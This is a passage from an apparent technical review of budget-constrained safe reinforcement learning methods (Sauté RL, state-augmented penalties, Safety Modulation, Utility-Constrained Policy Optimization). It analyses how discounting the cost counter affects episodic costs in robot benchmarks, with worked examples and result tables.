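| Before step | Remaining budget, cost discount 0.99 | Remaining budget, cost discount 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 138 | 100 | 25 |
| 500 | 3,805 | 25 |
| 525 | 4,863 | 0 |
| 526 | 4,911 | −1 |
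| End of episode | about 564,000 | −475 |

With a cost discount of 0.99, the remaining budget grows by about 1% on every safe step. Above 100, it grows even on unsafe steps, because the 1% growth more than replaces the one unit spent. The budget exceeds 100 after 138 safe steps, and the robot can then be unsafe for the rest of the episode. Starting from the converted threshold of 2.5 delays this point to step 367, which is still early enough for the late policy to pass.

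With a cost discount of 1, $z$ counts the unsafe steps left in the budget. The 26th unsafe step takes it below zero, and the penalty applies to the remaining 474 steps.

Sootla and colleagues used a cost discount of 1 in all their experiments, although their formal definition requires a value below 1. This is harmless here, unlike for the critics in *SaFormer*, because the cost discount appears only in the counter. The critic predicts the modified reward, and its discount factor stays at 0.99.

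The policy needs to see the counter. When Sootla and colleagues removed it from the state but kept the penalty, a robot balancing a double pendulum became too cautious and left much of its budget unused. Removing the counter did little harm in a simpler task where every episode started in nearly the same position, probably because the remaining budget was similar across episodes at any given step.

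### Late penalties and early choices

The reward is still discounted, so a penalty for a late overrun has little effect on early choices. In the earlier example, a route chosen at step 0 earns one extra unit of reward and causes 100 unsafe steps from step 600 on. With a budget of 25, the penalties start at step 626. Discounted to step 0, they add up to $0.18n$, so $n$ must be at least about 5.5 to outweigh the extra reward, ignoring the ordinary reward that the penalty replaces. If the budget does not run out until step 990, the nine remaining penalties add up to $0.0004n$, and $n$ must be at least about 2,450.

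A very large $n$ causes other problems. In the double pendulum task, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but some reappeared at values of 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical issues, since the task's ordinary reward per step is between 0 and 1.

The penalty also doesn't depend on the size of the overrun. Once the budget is used up, the robot receives $-n$ per step whether or not it takes more unsafe steps, so the penalty gives it no incentive to avoid them.

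Jiang, Mai and colleagues address both problems in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*. Their state includes the undiscounted cost so far. The reward stays unchanged while this total is within the budget. On the step where the total first exceeds the budget, the program subtracts $\lambda/\gamma^t$ times the total from the reward, where $\lambda$ is a penalty weight that the designer chooses. On each later step, it subtracts $\lambda c_t/\gamma^t$.

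The division cancels the discounting. In an episode with 40 unsafe steps, the agent receives no penalty on the first 25, the penalty for all 26 on the 26th, and the penalty for a single step on each of the remaining 14. The discounted return falls by exactly $40\lambda$, regardless of when the unsafe steps occur. An episode with 25 unsafe steps is not penalized.

The drawback is that the penalty can be very large. If the 26th violation comes at step 900, the penalty on that step is about $220{,}000\lambda$. It also depends on the step number, which is not part of the augmented state, so an accurate critic would need it as another input.

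Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough $\lambda$ keeps the expected cost within the budget. The best penalized policy must do at least as well as the best policy that never exceeds the budget, which limits how much it can lose to penalties and therefore how much over-budget episodes can add to its expected cost. A larger $\lambda$ shrinks that contribution until the unused budget from the other episodes can offset it. But a robot that can see its count of unsafe steps may be able to use exactly 25 in every episode. That leaves no unused budget, and the theorem then gives no finite value for $\lambda$.

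They also argue that their penalty is less conservative than the one in *Sauté RL*, using an example with three routes and a budget of 4. Two routes earn 8 and cost 5, while the third earns 3 and costs 3. The *Sauté RL* method always takes the third route and earns 3, while theirs earns 4 on average. However, they required their own policy to take each route at least 10% of the time and dropped this rule for the *Sauté RL* method. Without the rule, their policy would also always take the third route at the $\lambda$ they chose, 1.1. If only the expected cost has to stay within 4, the best policy takes an over-budget route half the time and earns 5.5 on average.

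### Past cost plus a discounted prediction

Penalizing an overrun when it happens may be too late to prevent it. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, therefore reduce the reward as soon as the expected total approaches the budget. They estimate this total as

$$x_t = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} c_k + Q_C(s_t,a_t),$$

the undiscounted cost so far plus a critic's prediction of future cost, discounted at 0.99. The program multiplies the reward by a weight that is close to 1 for most totals below the budget of 25, 0.67 at 24, zero at 25, −2 at 26 and −242 at 30. As described in the paper, the running total affects only this weight, and the policy doesn't observe it.

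The two parts of the sum use different criteria, so early in the episode it is far too low. Suppose a robot is unsafe on one step in 20, which adds up to 50 unsafe steps per episode, twice the budget. With a perfect critic that stops at step 1,000, the estimates are:

| Step | Cost so far | Predicted future cost | Sum | Actual episode total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 50 |
| 200 | 10 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 50 |
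| 400 | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 50 |
| 600 | 30 | 4.9 | 34.9 | 50 |
| 800 | 40 | 4.3 | 44.3 | 50 |

The robot receives nearly its full reward until shortly before step 400, although it was on course from the start to exceed the budget. For the route with 100 delayed violations, the sum at step 0 is only 0.15.

The program also caps the prediction at 25, so before the first violation the sum can't exceed 25 and the weight can't fall below zero. Predicted danger alone can therefore cancel the reward but can't turn it into a penalty. Another weakness is that a negative weight makes a negative reward positive. In Safety Gym's goal tasks, a robot that is over budget would earn a bonus for moving away from the goal.

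Despite these flaws, the method kept the average episodic cost close to 25 in six Safety Gym tasks. By the end of an episode, nearly all of the sum is cost already incurred, so any overrun shows up in it. The discounted constraint in the paper's problem statement is too loose to explain the low costs, so the undiscounted part of the sum must account for them.

### The same algorithm with and without discounted past cost

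Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, build a version of SAC that also adds past and future cost. For a budget $b$, their constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\ \text{past cost} + \text{future cost} - b)\bigr] \le 0.$$

The expected overrun has to be zero, so safe episodes can't offset unsafe ones. Estimating it requires the distribution of future cost, not just the mean, so the critic predicts 100 quantiles of that distribution. A Lagrange multiplier weights the expected overrun, with a separate value for each of 31 starting budgets from 0 to 30.

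As in *Safety Modulation*, the past cost in the state is undiscounted and the predicted future cost is discounted. But the discount factor in the navigation tasks is 0.999, so the mismatch is smaller. For the robot with 50 evenly spread violations, the discounted sum at step 0 would be about 32 instead of 5.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires also trained a version that discounts past cost using the same kind of update as in *Sauté RL*. This is the most direct experimental test of the two criteria so far, because the rest of the algorithm stays the same. The table shows mean episodic costs over five training runs with 1,000 test episodes each. The discount factor was 0.99 in the first three tasks, which have a speed limit, and 0.999 in the last.

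| Task | Past cost | Budget 0 | Budget 5 | Budget 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Undiscounted | 0.0 | 4.9 | 25.3 |
| | Discounted | 2.7 | 92.2 | 129.7 |
| Hopper | Undiscounted | 0.7 | 3.6 | 21.7 |
| | Discounted | 0.0 | 261.5 | 253.2 |
| Walker2d | Undiscounted | 0.3 | 5.2 | 25.6 |
| | Discounted | 0.4 | 249.4 | 273.5 |
| Car, goal (level 1) | Undiscounted | 1.5 | 2.2 | 11.0 |
| | Discounted | 0.7 | 1.7 | 18.9 |

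The results match the way the counter is calculated. When the budget is zero, the two criteria agree, and both versions have low costs. When the budget is positive and the discount factor is 0.99, the discounted allowance grows while the robot is safe, and costs rise to many times the budget.

A missing budget conversion explains part of the difference, but not the costs of about 250 at a budget of 5, which allows only about 50 evenly spread violations. Either the violations came late in the episode or the algorithm failed to enforce even the discounted limit. A failure to enforce it is plausible, since Moghimi and Ávila Pires also think the growing allowance makes learning harder by widening the range of states. They have no theory for combining undiscounted past cost with discounted future cost.

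Discounted reward still affects when the robot uses its budget. In the speed-limit tasks, Moghimi and Ávila Pires saw robots run too fast early on, use up the budget and then slow down. Discounting probably encourages this, because early speed earns more discounted reward, while a violation uses the same amount of budget whenever it happens.

### A search over discount factors

Moghimi and Ávila Pires tried discount factors of 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999, together with three learning rates for the critic, on both their own method and the OmniSafe baselines. Their method did best with 0.999 in the navigation tasks, 0.99 in most speed-limit tasks and 0.995 for the swimming robot. OmniSafe's default settings were generally best for the baselines.

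No single discount factor suits every algorithm and task, so a comparison that uses the same one throughout may favour the method it suits. Tuning each method separately is fairer, but the methods may then have different effective horizons, in which case the difference in their results no longer isolates the effect of the constraint. The reported results are for the best settings, so they don't show how much the discount factor alone contributed.

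In the level 1 goal task for Car, most of the full method's lead over PPO-Lagrangian came from components other than the counter, such as the richer critic and training targets that include ten observed steps. The full method earned 33.3 at a cost of 11.0, against 14.8 at 22.6 for PPO-Lagrangian. A version with an ordinary limit on mean cost and no counter in the state earned 36.7 at 19.2, also within the budget of 25.

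Results from different papers are even harder to compare. Belouadah and colleagues report a reward of 27.70 for PPO-Lagrangian in what appears to be the same Car task, nearly twice the 14.8 found here. Moghimi and Ávila Pires warn that some papers change the simulation's time step or switch off random floor layouts, which can greatly affect reward and cost. Readers need to know these settings, the discount factor and the cost criterion before ranking methods from separate tables.

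### A stricter budget

Most of these methods limit the cost of each episode, while the usual benchmark limits only the mean cost across episodes. In a Safety Gym task with a budget of 20, Sootla and colleagues found that TRPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 19.2, but about one episode in ten had a cost of 52 or more. With their method, at least 99% of episodes had no cost, and reward fell only from 2.96 to 2.77. The unconstrained agent's mean cost was 16.2, so the limit on the mean required no change in behaviour.

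The stricter limit can reduce reward. In the level 2 goal task for Point, the method of Moghimi and Ávila Pires earned a reward of 10.2 at a mean cost of 15.4. A version that limited only the mean, trained separately for a budget of 25, earned 15.9 at a mean cost of 24.2. Episodes went over budget 19% of the time with the stricter constraint and 37% of the time with the mean constraint. A designer who cares only about the mean would give up about a third of the reward without any benefit.

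A per-episode budget can also be impossible to meet if some random floor layouts leave no safe path. Sootla and colleagues kept the hazards in fixed positions to avoid this. Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested OmniSafe's PPO version of the method with random layouts, and even its mean cost exceeded a budget of 25 in 6 of 16 navigation tasks. With a budget of 5, the mean cost was too high in all 16, ranging from 6.1 to 18.1.
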